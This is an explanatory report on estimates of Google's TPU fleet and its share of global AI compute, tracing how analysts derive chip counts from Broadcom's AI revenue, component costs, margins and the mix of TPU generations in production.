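# Estimates of Google's TPU fleet size and its share of global AI compute

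## TPUs, their makers, and what counts as Google's fleet

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It has used them for over a decade, at first for tasks such as voice recognition and translation, and now also to train and run its Gemini models. Google publishes each generation's speed and memory but not how many chips it has bought. Outside analysts have tried to estimate the number because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI development.

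The best-known estimate comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. It estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs supplied almost 4 million of these H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval (the range containing nine in ten of the model's simulated results) of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The rest came from chips that Google bought from other makers, chiefly Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts TPUs at around three quarters of Google's computing power, which is the same estimate rounded more loosely.

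### What a TPU is

A TPU is specialized for multiplying large matrices quickly, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the core of the chip is a grid of thousands of small arithmetic units. Data enters the grid once and flows from unit to unit as the results add up, so the chip seldom fetches intermediate values from memory. TPUs also work with short numbers, 16 or 8 bits long. Neural networks tolerate the lost precision, and on most generations halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed.

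Google links the chips into pods through a dedicated network, and cloud customers can rent part of a pod. Starting with the fifth generation, the chips came in a cheaper version and a larger one. In *Enabling next-generation AI workloads*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer described the v5e as Google's most cost-efficient TPU to date and the v5p as its most powerful. The sixth generation, Trillium, continued the cheaper line. The seventh, Ironwood, is a large chip. Google launched it in April 2025, and insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025) listed configurations of 256 and 9,216 chips.

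The specifications below are Google's own. They come from Google Cloud's *TPU v4*, *TPU v5e*, *TPU v5p*, *TPU v6e* and *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, except those for the eighth generation, which come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The v4 date is from a talk by two Google engineers, Jouppi and Swing (2023), and the Trillium date is from *Google TPUs Series*, a set of online presentations. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second per chip.

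| Generation | Date | Main purpose | Peak 16-bit speed | Peak 8-bit speed | Memory per chip | Largest pod (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | In production from 2020 | Training | 275 | 275 | 32 GiB | 4,096 |
| v5e | 2023 | Low-cost training and serving | 197 | 393 | 16 GB | 256 |
| v5p | December 2023 | Training large models | 459 | 459 or 918 (see below) | 95 GiB | 8,960 |
| v6e (Trillium) | May 2024 | Training and serving | 918 | 1,836 | 32 GB | 256 |
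| v7 (Ironwood) | April 2025 | Large-scale training and serving | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 GiB | 9,216 |
| 8t | April 2026 | Large-scale training | – | – | 216 GB | 9,600 |
| 8i | April 2026 | Serving and reasoning | – | – | 288 GB | 1,152 (1,024 active) |

Google has given two 8-bit speeds for the v5p, one for each kind of 8-bit number. Its current documentation lists 459 trillion operations per second for floating-point numbers (FP8), no faster than at 16 bits. At launch, Google gave 918 trillion for whole numbers (int8), a figure that still appears in press coverage such as TweakTown's *Google's new Cloud TPU v5p chip for AI training*.

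Gupta and Mugazambi give only 4-bit speeds for the 8t and 8i, 12,600 and 10,100 trillion operations per second respectively. They write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the 8t's matrix unit, which would put its 8-bit speed near 6,300 trillion. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, November 2026) adds two more systems, the 8tx for confidential workloads and the 8i Max, which has twice the computing power of the 8i. Google's product page lists all four as "coming soon", so estimates for the end of 2025 include none of them.

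TPU counts depend on whether the unit is a core, a device, a chip or a package. Google names v4 slices by their processor cores, two to a chip, so a "v4-4096" contains 2,048 chips. Each Ironwood chip consists of two smaller dies that appear in software as separate devices, so the device count is twice the chip count. The 8i Max has two chips on one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

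### Who makes the chips

Google defines the TPU's architecture. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns Google's specifications into a physical design that a factory can produce, and it orders production. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) dates the partnership to 2014 and credits it with seven generations of TPU. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the processor dies and uses a process called CoWoS to package them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which specialist memory firms supply.

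Broadcom has also handled the purchasing. *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) describes a turnkey arrangement in which Broadcom buys the HBM, adds a markup of 15–20%, and sells Google the finished product. Most of what Google spent on the TPUs in its fleet at the end of 2025 therefore passed through the accounts of one listed company, and analysts use those accounts to estimate the fleet's size.

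That opening is narrowing because Google has brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese firm best known for phone chips. Tom's Hardware credits MediaTek with helping develop Ironwood, and Jon Peddie Research's *Ironwood chetyorka* says it worked on the input and output circuits, which move data on and off the processor. MediaTek has a larger role in the eighth generation. Counterpoint Research reports that on one of the new chips, Google designs the compute die and buys the HBM itself, while MediaTek provides the input/output die. According to TrendForce, another market-research firm, MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, said in July 2026 that the company's first AI chip of this type would enter mass production in the fourth quarter.

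Sources disagree about which TPU MediaTek is working on. Counterpoint Research identifies it as the 8t, whereas heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* says Broadcom is working on the 8t and MediaTek is leading on the 8i. For a fleet count, the number of chips matters more than which model they are. Counterpoint Research forecast about 400,000 MediaTek-partnered TPUs in 2026 and close to 5 million in 2028. An estimate based on Broadcom's revenue alone will miss them. Adding MediaTek's revenue would only partly fix the estimate, since the memory that Google buys directly would appear in neither company's sales. More suppliers may follow. TrendForce also reports a deal between Google and the chip designer Marvell, and a possible role for AMD in the tenth generation.

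### The H100-equivalent

An Ironwood is nearly twelve times as fast as a v5e at 8-bit arithmetic, so a bare count of TPUs says little about computing power. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides by the same figure for an Nvidia H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. The H100's figure is about 1,979 trillion. An Ironwood's is 4,614 trillion, so one Ironwood is about 2.3 H100e and a million of them are 2.3 million H100e. (These are "dense" speeds. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data.)

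By the same division, a v4 equals 0.14 H100e, a v5e 0.20 and a Trillium 0.93. The almost 4 million H100e of TPUs would therefore be about 1.7 million chips if they were all Ironwoods, or 20 million if all were v5e. The real fleet is a mixture, so the chip count depends heavily on the proportions.

Comparing chips by 8-bit speed affects the older ones most. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers and a v4 is not, so a v4 would be worth 0.28 H100e on a 16-bit measure, twice its 8-bit value. The v5p is worth 0.23 or 0.46 H100e, depending on which of its two 8-bit speeds is correct. Epoch AI uses each chip's maximum 8-bit specification, which suggests 0.46.

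Epoch AI also warns that the conversion is approximate, and most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Chips differ in memory and software too. Trillium, for example, is close to an H100 in speed but has 32 GB of memory to the H100's 80. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) argue in *TPUv7* that Nvidia's rated speeds are inflated, because chips of the H100's generation reached only about 80% of their rated peak in tests built to maximise throughput. They think TPUs come closer to their rated peak, though they offer this as a belief about Ironwood, not a measurement of the whole fleet. If they are right, H100e somewhat understates what a TPU can do in training.

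### Made, owned, running, used

"Google's TPUs" can mean four different quantities, and news reports often swap one for another.

The number of TPUs made includes those delivered to other companies, but until recently it was almost the same as the number Google owned. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats Google as the only direct customer for TPUs until sales to outside companies begin in 2026. In the largest early deal, according to Patel and colleagues, the AI developer Anthropic arranged to get a million Ironwoods, of which Broadcom would sell 400,000 directly to Anthropic and Google would rent out the other 600,000 through its cloud business. Google would never own the 400,000 sold by Broadcom. Vahdat now counts nearly 100 TPU customers, and Google lets customers install the chips in their own data centres.

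Owned chips are those delivered to Google and not yet retired, whether or not they have been switched on. The 5 million H100e figure is an estimate of this total. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so Anthropic's 600,000 rented chips would count toward Google's total once delivered. It applies no strict legal test of ownership. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns every TPU so far to Google, and Epoch AI plans to revisit this as outside sales begin. The data start in the first quarter of 2022, so they omit v4 chips delivered in 2020 and 2021. This omission makes little difference to total computing power, since even a million v4s would add only 0.14 million H100e.

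Running chips are the part of the owned fleet that Google has installed and put to use. Broadcom may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, before Google receives them, and installation then takes weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, with a one-quarter delay between sale and use, around 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. The fleet was growing so fast that a single quarter's deliveries made up a fifth of it.

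Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers but also runs Gemini for businesses. The other half is split between Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, and products such as Search and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. The median is under a third of what Google owned. Google has also begun to rent capacity from SpaceX, so not all the compute it uses is its own.

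Comparing the compute one company owns with the compute another uses is misleading. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, nearly all of it rented. That was about a third of the 5 million H100e that Google owned, but roughly the same amount as DeepMind used.

### Why analysts have to infer the number

Nvidia sells its chips to other companies and reports the revenue every quarter. An analyst can start from that figure, divide it among Nvidia's products, and estimate an average price for each. The division and the prices involve guesswork, but the total is known.

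Google has bought TPUs mainly for its own use, so there is no comparable sales figure. Its financial reports don't show the number of TPUs either, because they combine TPU spending with buildings, networking and Nvidia chips under capital expenditure, and include TPU rental income in Google Cloud revenue.

Analysts therefore estimate the number of TPUs from what Google spends on them. Epoch AI first estimates that spending from Broadcom's remarks to investors and from press reports, according to its *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. It then estimates the price Google pays per chip by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the total cost of the components (the bill of materials). Dividing spending by price gives the number of chips, which Epoch AI converts to H100e using the speeds in Google's documentation. The Nvidia calculation starts from a reported total, but the TPU calculation divides one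 estimate by another, so an error in either affects the result. If the true price is 20% lower than assumed, for example, Google has 25% more chips than estimated.

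## From Broadcom's revenue to Google's spending on TPUs

The estimate of Google's TPU spending starts from the AI semiconductor revenue that Broadcom reports each quarter. This revenue comes from custom AI chips, which Broadcom calls XPUs and which include TPUs, and from the switches, lasers and other networking parts that link AI chips together. An analyst subtracts the networking revenue to get XPU revenue, then subtracts what other customers paid for their XPUs to get Google's spending on TPUs.

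The figures get less reliable at each step. Broadcom's financial tables divide its sales only into semiconductors and software, so the AI total is a category that management defines and reports in press releases. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, usually gives the networking share as a round percentage on a call with investors. Broadcom does not disclose how much XPU revenue comes from each customer, and Epoch AI lists this split among the main uncertainties in its TPU model.

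### Fiscal 2024

The calculation is simplest for 2024, when Broadcom had two main XPU customers, Google and Meta, and Meta disclosed what it paid. Broadcom's AI revenue for the fiscal year was $12.2 billion. Its executives said on earnings calls that XPUs made up roughly 65–70% of AI revenue, from which Epoch AI estimates XPU revenue of $8–8.5 billion. Subtracting the roughly $987 million Meta reported spending with Broadcom that year leaves about $7–7.5 billion for Google, or about 88% of XPU revenue.

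Some of Meta's $987 million payment may have been for engineering work or networking parts rather than XPUs. Tan sat on Meta's board, and US rules require companies to disclose large dealings with a director's firm, whatever the money was for. Deka (2024), in *Meta paid about $500 million to Broadcom for components in 2023*, reported that the previous year's payment covered components and services such as design and engineering. Subtracting the full $987 million would then make the estimate for Google slightly too low. If only two-thirds went on XPUs, for example, Google's spending would be about $0.3 billion higher. But the calculation also leaves out any smaller XPU customers, which would make the estimate slightly too high.

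### Fiscal 2025

Broadcom's AI revenue grew 65% in fiscal 2025 to $20 billion, according to Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the company's December 2025 call. Broadcom said XPUs made up 65% of its AI revenue in the third quarter. Epoch AI applies that share to the whole year and gets about $13 billion in XPU revenue. It attributes about $12 billion of that to Google, based on estimates that Google accounted for around 90%.

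Because the 90% figure is an outside estimate, Epoch AI checks the result in other ways. Google's capital expenditure rose roughly 75%, from $52 billion in 2024 to $91–93 billion in 2025. If its spending with Broadcom grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12–13 billion. This check is loose because TPU spending may have grown faster or slower than the rest of capital expenditure, and because any error in the 2024 estimate carries over. If XPU revenue was only $13 billion, the top of the range is too high, because it would leave no XPU revenue from Meta.

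A second check comes from the bank HSBC, which forecast that Google would provide 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026. Epoch AI reasons that the share was probably higher in 2025, perhaps 85% or more, because Broadcom was due to expand its work for other customers in 2026. At 85%, Google's spending would be $11.1 billion. Other analysts' models put it between $11 billion and $13 billion, but these analysts probably rely on the same Broadcom disclosures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

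Repeating the 2024 subtraction for 2025 gives a figure below $12 billion. *Meta paid $15.6 billion to Broadcom last year* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025. The article is careless (the $15.6 billion in its headline is probably the same sum in yuan), but subtracting $2.3 billion would leave $10.7 billion for Google, or 82% of XPU revenue. Meta's payment also covered design services and parts it bought indirectly. If two-thirds of the payment went on XPUs, Google's spending would be about $11.5 billion. A range of roughly $10.7–12 billion seems more reasonable than $12 billion alone.

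Analysts may soon lose the Meta figure. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) announced that Tan would leave the board in May 2026, which removes the reason for disclosing the payments. Meta's purchases are meanwhile set to grow. Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) reported an expanded partnership that includes more than a gigawatt of custom chips. (AI companies often measure large chip orders by the electrical power the chips will draw.)

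### The 2026 quarters

Epoch AI estimated TPU revenue for the second quarter of fiscal 2026 from Broadcom's forecast. Broadcom expected $10.7 billion of AI revenue, with networking rising to about 40% of it. That put networking at $4.28 billion and XPUs at $6.42 billion. Epoch AI assumed that TPUs would make up 85% of XPU revenue, or $5.46 billion.

Broadcom's forecast was close. Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $10.8 billion for the quarter, and Tan put networking at "almost 40%" of that, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. XPU revenue was therefore about $6.5 billion. The results can't be used to confirm or correct the 85% figure.

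Broadcom's AI revenue then rose sharply to $16.7 billion in the third quarter, and the company forecast $21.7 billion for the fourth (Broadcom, 2026). Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Tan as saying that XPUs made up 73% of third-quarter AI revenue.

The table below lists these figures in order. The revenue for the third quarter of 2025 comes from Converge Digest, and the next two revenue figures come from Statementdog. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is Broadcom's forecast, which is consistent with Tan's later remark that AI revenue for the first half was around $19 billion. XPU revenue is the product of the two columns before it.

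| Fiscal quarter | Quarter ended | AI revenue ($bn) | XPU share | XPU revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 3 August 2025 | 5.2 | 65% | 3.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 2 November 2025 | 6.5 | 65% (assumed) | 4.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 8.2 (forecast) | about 67% | 5.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 3 May 2026 | 10.8 | just over 60% | 6.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 16.7 | 73% | 12.2 |
| Q4 2026 | 1 November 2026 | 21.7 (forecast) | – | – |

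XPU revenue nearly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The third quarter's $12.2 billion equalled Broadcom's AI revenue for all of fiscal 2024. Tan also said that XPU shipments had grown more than 3.5 times in a year, which is consistent with the rise in revenue from $3.4 billion in the table.

The networking share can change quickly, partly because Broadcom also sells networking parts for clusters that contain none of its XPUs. Tan told investors in June that the share would probably not go above 40% and that around 30% was more normal, according to MarketBeat. Applying the second quarter's 60% XPU share to the third quarter would have given XPU revenue of $10 billion, which is 18% too low.

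### Google's share once other companies buy TPUs

By the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Google's spending clearly no longer accounted for all spending on TPUs. Tan said on the September 2026 call that Broadcom had delivered Ironwood TPUs in high volume to both Anthropic and Google, according to Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Broadcom also shipped OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, and now has six XPU customers.

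This affects how to read the 85% that Epoch AI assumed for the second quarter. That figure comes from a study of how much factory capacity and memory each chip design uses, which counts every TPU under Google, whoever buys it, because Google designed it. The $5.46 billion therefore estimates all buyers' spending on TPUs, and Google's own spending was lower if Anthropic was already receiving chips from Broadcom. HSBC's 78% is similarly ambiguous, since a forecaster could count TPUs for Anthropic as Google's business or as Anthropic's.

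The table below shows Google's spending if its share of XPU revenue was 85%, 70% or 50%. The full-year row assumes that Broadcom met its fourth-quarter forecast and that XPUs again made up 73% of AI revenue.

| Period | XPU revenue ($bn) | Google at 85% | Google at 70% | Google at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026, as forecast | 6.42 | 5.46 | 4.49 | 3.21 |
| Q3 2026 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
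| Fiscal 2026, projected | 40 | 34 | 28 | 20 |

Moving from 85% to 70% cuts Google's estimated spending by 18% and, at a given price and mix of chips, cuts the number of TPUs by the same proportion. Over fiscal 2026 the difference is about $6 billion, roughly half of what Google spent on TPUs in fiscal 2025.

Anthropic's orders with Broadcom in late 2025, worth $10 billion and $11 billion, suggest that 85% is too high for Google's own purchases in fiscal 2026. If Broadcom delivered only the first order during the fiscal year, and all of it counted as XPU revenue, Anthropic's share would be about 25% and Google's at most 75%. If Broadcom delivered both, Anthropic's share would be just over half, making it the largest XPU customer already. That is hard to reconcile with Tan's statement, in the call transcribed by Statementdog, that Anthropic is on track to *become* the largest in 2027. Some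 of the $21 billion therefore probably falls after the fiscal year's end on 1 November, or outside XPU revenue. Google's share of the fiscal 2026 total was plausibly between a half and three-quarters, though this range is based only on the two order values and Tan's remark.

Google's share should fall further in 2027. Broadcom plans to ship about 10 gigawatts of chips that year, including 5 gigawatts for Anthropic and 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI. Google, Meta and two other customers would share the remaining 3.7 gigawatts. Revenue per gigawatt varies by customer, so shares of revenue could differ somewhat from shares of gigawatts, but applying the 85% figure to 2027 would overstate Google's spending by a factor of two or more.

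Google's spending can still grow while its share of Broadcom's AI revenue falls. Broadcom forecasts about $115 billion of AI revenue for fiscal 2027, double the 2026 figure. Tan also said that Broadcom plans to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year under a long-term agreement with Google. The phrase is vague, but it suggests at least $20 billion a year, compared with about $12 billion in fiscal 2025. Analysts can use it to roughly check Google's spending without guessing the other customers' shares.

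### Racks and MediaTek's chips

XPU revenue is a good guide to chip purchases only if Broadcom is selling chips alone, and in December 2025 it seemed to be selling whole racks. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* quoted Tan describing the first Anthropic order as one for "TPU Ironwood racks". A rack is a cabinet of AI chips, and its price also covers parts such as cabling, power supplies and cooling. In its summary of the same call, Statementdog also mentions sales of whole systems and expects them to lower Broadcom's profit margin.

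Rack sales to Anthropic could inflate the estimate for Google. Suppose that Broadcom's XPU revenue in one quarter included $1 billion from Anthropic for rack parts other than chips. An analyst who assigned 70% of XPU revenue to Google would add $0.7 billion to Google's spending, even though Google had bought nothing extra. Dividing that spending by the price of a chip would then count rack parts as TPUs.

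Broadcom has since ruled out rack sales. When an analyst asked in June 2026 whether it would sell racks or chips, Tan answered, "No rack. It's all chips," according to MarketBeat, and the chief financial officer agreed. That makes rack sales a smaller concern for the second half of fiscal 2026, when most of the revenue arrived. The change also makes the original $10 billion and $11 billion figures less useful for estimating Anthropic's share. If those figures were prices for full racks, Anthropic would pay Broadcom less for the chips alone, and Google's share of XPU revenue would be higher.

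Broadcom's revenue leaves out the TPUs that Google develops with MediaTek, which creates the opposite error of understating Google's spending. In the September call, Tan identified MediaTek's chip as the "v8t", which supports Counterpoint Research's account over heise online's. He added that Broadcom was already shipping the 8i, although work on MediaTek's chip had begun earlier.

The amount missing from Broadcom's revenue is probably small in 2026. Counterpoint Research forecasts about 400,000 MediaTek TPUs for the year, slightly fewer than the 441,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Broadcom in the first calendar quarter alone. Any delay to the 8t would reduce the missing amount further. If MediaTek's volumes grow as Counterpoint expects, Broadcom's revenue will no longer be enough to estimate Google's total spending on TPUs by 2028.

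The agreement between Google and Broadcom doesn't solve this problem. Tan described Google's commitment as a very substantial amount of money, and said he expected Google to use other suppliers too. Google could therefore meet its commitment to Broadcom and still buy any number of additional TPUs elsewhere.

### Fiscal and calendar quarters

Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, so its fiscal 2025 includes November and December 2024 but not the same months of 2025. Broadcom's AI revenue was about $4.1 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2025, and it forecast $8.2 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Replacing two-thirds of the earlier quarter's revenue with two-thirds of the later quarter's raises the 2025 total from $20 billion to about $22.7 billion. If XPUs make up 65% of AI revenue and Google accounts for 90% of XPU revenue, Google's TPU spending for calendar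 2025 would be about $13.3 billion instead of $11.7 billion.

Epoch AI makes a similar adjustment by interpolating its chip counts between fiscal quarters. The adjustment has become larger as growth has accelerated. July to September 2026 includes roughly one month of Broadcom's third fiscal quarter and two months of its fourth. If Broadcom met its forecast, its AI revenue for those three months was about $20 billion, a fifth more than the $16.7 billion it reported for the third fiscal quarter.

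## From spending to chip counts: prices and production mix

Epoch AI converts Google's TPU spending into chip counts using a price for each generation, which it estimates from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's margin. It also estimates which generations Broadcom was making each quarter, because an Ironwood costs more than four times as much as a v5e.

### What a TPU costs to make

The bill of materials has four parts: the processor die, the memory, the packaging, and everything else on the module.

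TSMC charges for dies by the wafer, the silicon disc from which it cuts them. Epoch AI puts the price of a 12-inch wafer at about $17,500 on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and $19,000–20,000 on the newer 3-nanometre process. Die size determines how many dies fit on a wafer, and typically 50–85% of them work, with larger dies failing more often. For example, if 70 dies fit on a 5-nanometre wafer and 70% of them work, each working die costs about $360.

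Memory is easier to price because Google publishes how much each chip has. HBM generally costs $10–20 per gigabyte, according to Epoch AI. Ironwood's 192 GB would cost about $1,900–3,800, and Trillium's 32 GB would cost $320–640.

For packaging, Epoch AI assumes that the type of CoWoS TPUs use costs $12,000 per wafer and divides that by the number of packages on the wafer. Between 95% and 99% of packages work. A failed package also wastes the die and memory inside it, so the model raises the cost of both slightly. The remaining parts include the circuit board and power-delivery hardware, which come to about $250 for a v5e.

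Memory accounts for much of the difference in cost between generations. Patel and colleagues point out that the v5p and Trillium use the same 5-nanometre process and a similar area of silicon. Yet Epoch AI estimates that a v5p costs $2,300–2,900 to make and a Trillium $1,600–1,900, a gap of about $850 between the midpoints. The v5p has roughly 63 GB more memory, which would cost about $950 at $15 per gigabyte, enough to explain the whole gap.

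The estimate leaves out networking, as the spending figure does. Component prices are uncertain because large buyers negotiate their own terms, so Broadcom may pay more or less for wafers and memory than analysts report.

### Broadcom's margin

Gross margin is the share of the sale price left after the cost of making the product. It gives the price as follows:

price = cost / (1 − margin)

Epoch AI considers a Broadcom margin of 50% to 65% plausible. A TPU that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin, $2,500 at 60%, and about $2,860 at 65%. For the same production cost, the price is therefore 43% higher at the top of the range than at the bottom.

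Broadcom doesn't report a margin for XPUs, so the evidence comes mostly from its executives' remarks. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips "can command margins similar to our corporate gross margin", which was then around 75%. But in 2025 the company consistently told investors that XPUs had lower margins than the business as a whole, and hinted that they were also below the average for its semiconductor division, which was in the mid to high 60s. UBS estimated the XPU margin at 55%.

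On the earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion that XPU margins had fallen to 45–50%. Tan said that yields and costs had improved and that the AI business would be "fairly consistent" with the rest of Broadcom's semiconductor business. The semiconductor division's margin was 68% that quarter, and Epoch AI interprets the remark as implying a margin of about 60–65% for XPUs. However, Tan had a reason to reassure investors, and the answer referred to AI products in general, which include networking.

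Broadcom's later guidance supports Tan, though. AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings* reports that Broadcom forecast a company-wide gross margin of about 73% for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, down from 78% a year earlier, because XPUs made up more of its sales. Broadcom expected revenue of $34.8 billion, with $26.1 billion from semiconductors and $8.7 billion from software. Even if the software cost nothing to supply, semiconductors would need a gross margin of 64% for the company to reach 73%.

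If XPUs again made up 73% of AI revenue, they would bring in about $15.8 billion of the $26.1 billion. For XPUs to earn a margin of only 50%, Broadcom's other chips would have to earn about 86%, which seems far too high for a division that recently averaged 68%. If software instead earns 90% and the other chips 75%, XPUs would earn about 62%. That 62% is an average across all XPU customers, and Google may have negotiated a lower margin than newer customers did.

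If Broadcom's margin rose because its costs fell, as Tan's answer suggests, Google may be paying the same price per chip as before. An analyst who raised the margin but kept the old cost estimate would then overstate the price and underestimate how many chips Google bought.

### Prices by generation

The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates of cost and price. The last column is the median price divided by each chip's H100e value, which for the v5p is based on the higher of the two 8-bit speeds.

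| Generation | Cost to make | Price to Google | Median price | Median price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 | $24,000 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | $14,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | $13,000 |
| v6e (Trillium) | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | $4,400 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | $5,100 |

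A semiconductor research firm estimated prices of $3,000 for the v5e, $6,000 for the v5p and $4,000 for the v6e, close to Epoch AI's medians. It put the v7 at only $8,000, while The Information, a technology news outlet, reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000.

The $8,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's cost estimate. If a v7 costs about $5,050 to make and sells for $8,000, Broadcom's margin would be 37%, below even the 45–50% that Tan rejected. The margin would be 58% at $12,000 and 61% at $13,000.

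The way Broadcom charges for memory may explain the lower price. Epoch AI applies the same margin to every component, but Counterpoint Research reported that Broadcom adds only 15–20% to the cost of the HBM. If the v7's memory costs about $2,900 and Broadcom earns a 60% margin on everything else, the price comes to roughly $8,800. Broadcom's overall margin on the chip would then be about 43%, which doesn't fit the company's guidance for late 2026 unless Google gets much better terms than other customers. A v7 price of around $12,000 therefore seems more likely, but $8,000–9,000 isn't impossible for Google.

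Prices per chip are much higher for complete racks. Patel and colleagues' valuation of Anthropic's first order, which was for finished racks, works out to about $25,000 per chip. Dividing Google's chip spending by that figure instead of $12,000 would give less than half as many TPUs.

Using Nvidia's prices would be even more misleading. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia B200 costs about $6,400 to make, roughly a quarter more than a v7. The B200's price in Epoch's database is about $37,000, three times the v7's, largely because Nvidia's margin is much higher than Broadcom's.

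### Which chips Broadcom was making

The average price also depends on the production mix, which is each generation's share of the chips Broadcom ships in a quarter. Epoch AI assumes in its model that TPU production changes over quickly. Broadcom tends to switch production from one TPU to its successor with little overlap, whereas Nvidia and AMD typically keep making the old chip while they phase in a new one over several quarters.

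Epoch AI's model divides TPU production into two parallel lines. The cheaper chips progress from the v4 to the v5e and then the v6e, while the large training chips progress from the v5p to the v7. A table in Google's *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) instead lists the v4 with the v5p as "powerful" TPUs, installed four to a server, and puts the v5e and v6e among the "versatile" ones, installed eight to a server. The difference has little effect on recent counts because v4 production ends in 2023 in Epoch's model.

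Google's announcements help date each changeover, but only roughly. Epoch AI assumes that production starts before or around the time Google offers a preview to cloud customers, and reaches full volume by general release. The v5e went into volume production several months before its August 2023 preview. Patel and colleagues write that Google used to announce a TPU only once it was deploying the next one, but now announces each TPU as its production ramps up. Analysts therefore can't assume the same gap between production and announcement for every generation.

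The table below gives the resulting counts in thousands of chips. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI's January 2026 data, and those for 2026 from its later study of chip components. The January data cover only about the first month of the fourth quarter of 2025, so the table omits that quarter.

| Calendar quarter | v5e | v5p | v6e | v7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 416 | 83 | – | – | 500 |
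| Q2 2024 | 375 | 145 | – | – | 519 |
| Q3 2024 | 358 | 160 | 40 | – | 559 |
| Q4 2024 | 301 | 134 | 173 | – | 609 |
| Q1 2025 | 96 | 96 | 405 | – | 597 |
| Q2 2025 | – | 32 | 659 | – | 691 |
| Q3 2025 | – | – | 729 | 51 | 781 |
| Q1 2026 | – | – | 131 | 310 | 441 |

The move from v5e to v6e looks more gradual here than a quick switch would, partly because converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters can make a sudden change in November appear as a mix of both chips across two calendar quarters.

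Little public information exists about the production mix. Epoch AI says its estimates rely heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts, and the true mix could differ substantially. According to its *Changelog*, feedback from experts led it in January 2026 to model faster changeovers between TPU generations, with the v5e gone by the end of 2024 and the v6e dominant by early 2025. It also lowered its margin range for chips sold after fiscal 2023 from 50–70% to 50–65%. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their total computing power by 36%.

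### What $12 billion buys

The revision had such uneven effects because the same money buys very different amounts of computing power depending on the TPU generation. The table below shows what $12 billion, roughly Google's TPU spending in fiscal 2025, would buy if Google spent it all on one type of chip.

| Chip | Price | Chips bought (millions) | H100e bought (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
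| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| v7, lowest reported price | $8,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| v7, highest reported price | $13,000 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

At the median prices, the same spending would buy Google almost three times as many v6e chips as v7s but only about 17% more computing power. Misdating the switch from v6e to v7 by a quarter would therefore cause a large error in the estimated number of chips but only a small one in the estimated computing power.

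An error in the date of the switch from v5e to v6e affects the estimate of computing power much more than the chip count. A dollar spent on v6e buys about three times as much computing power as a dollar spent on v5e, so assuming the switch happened a few months earlier adds a lot of H100e. It also slightly lowers the chip count, because each v6e costs more.

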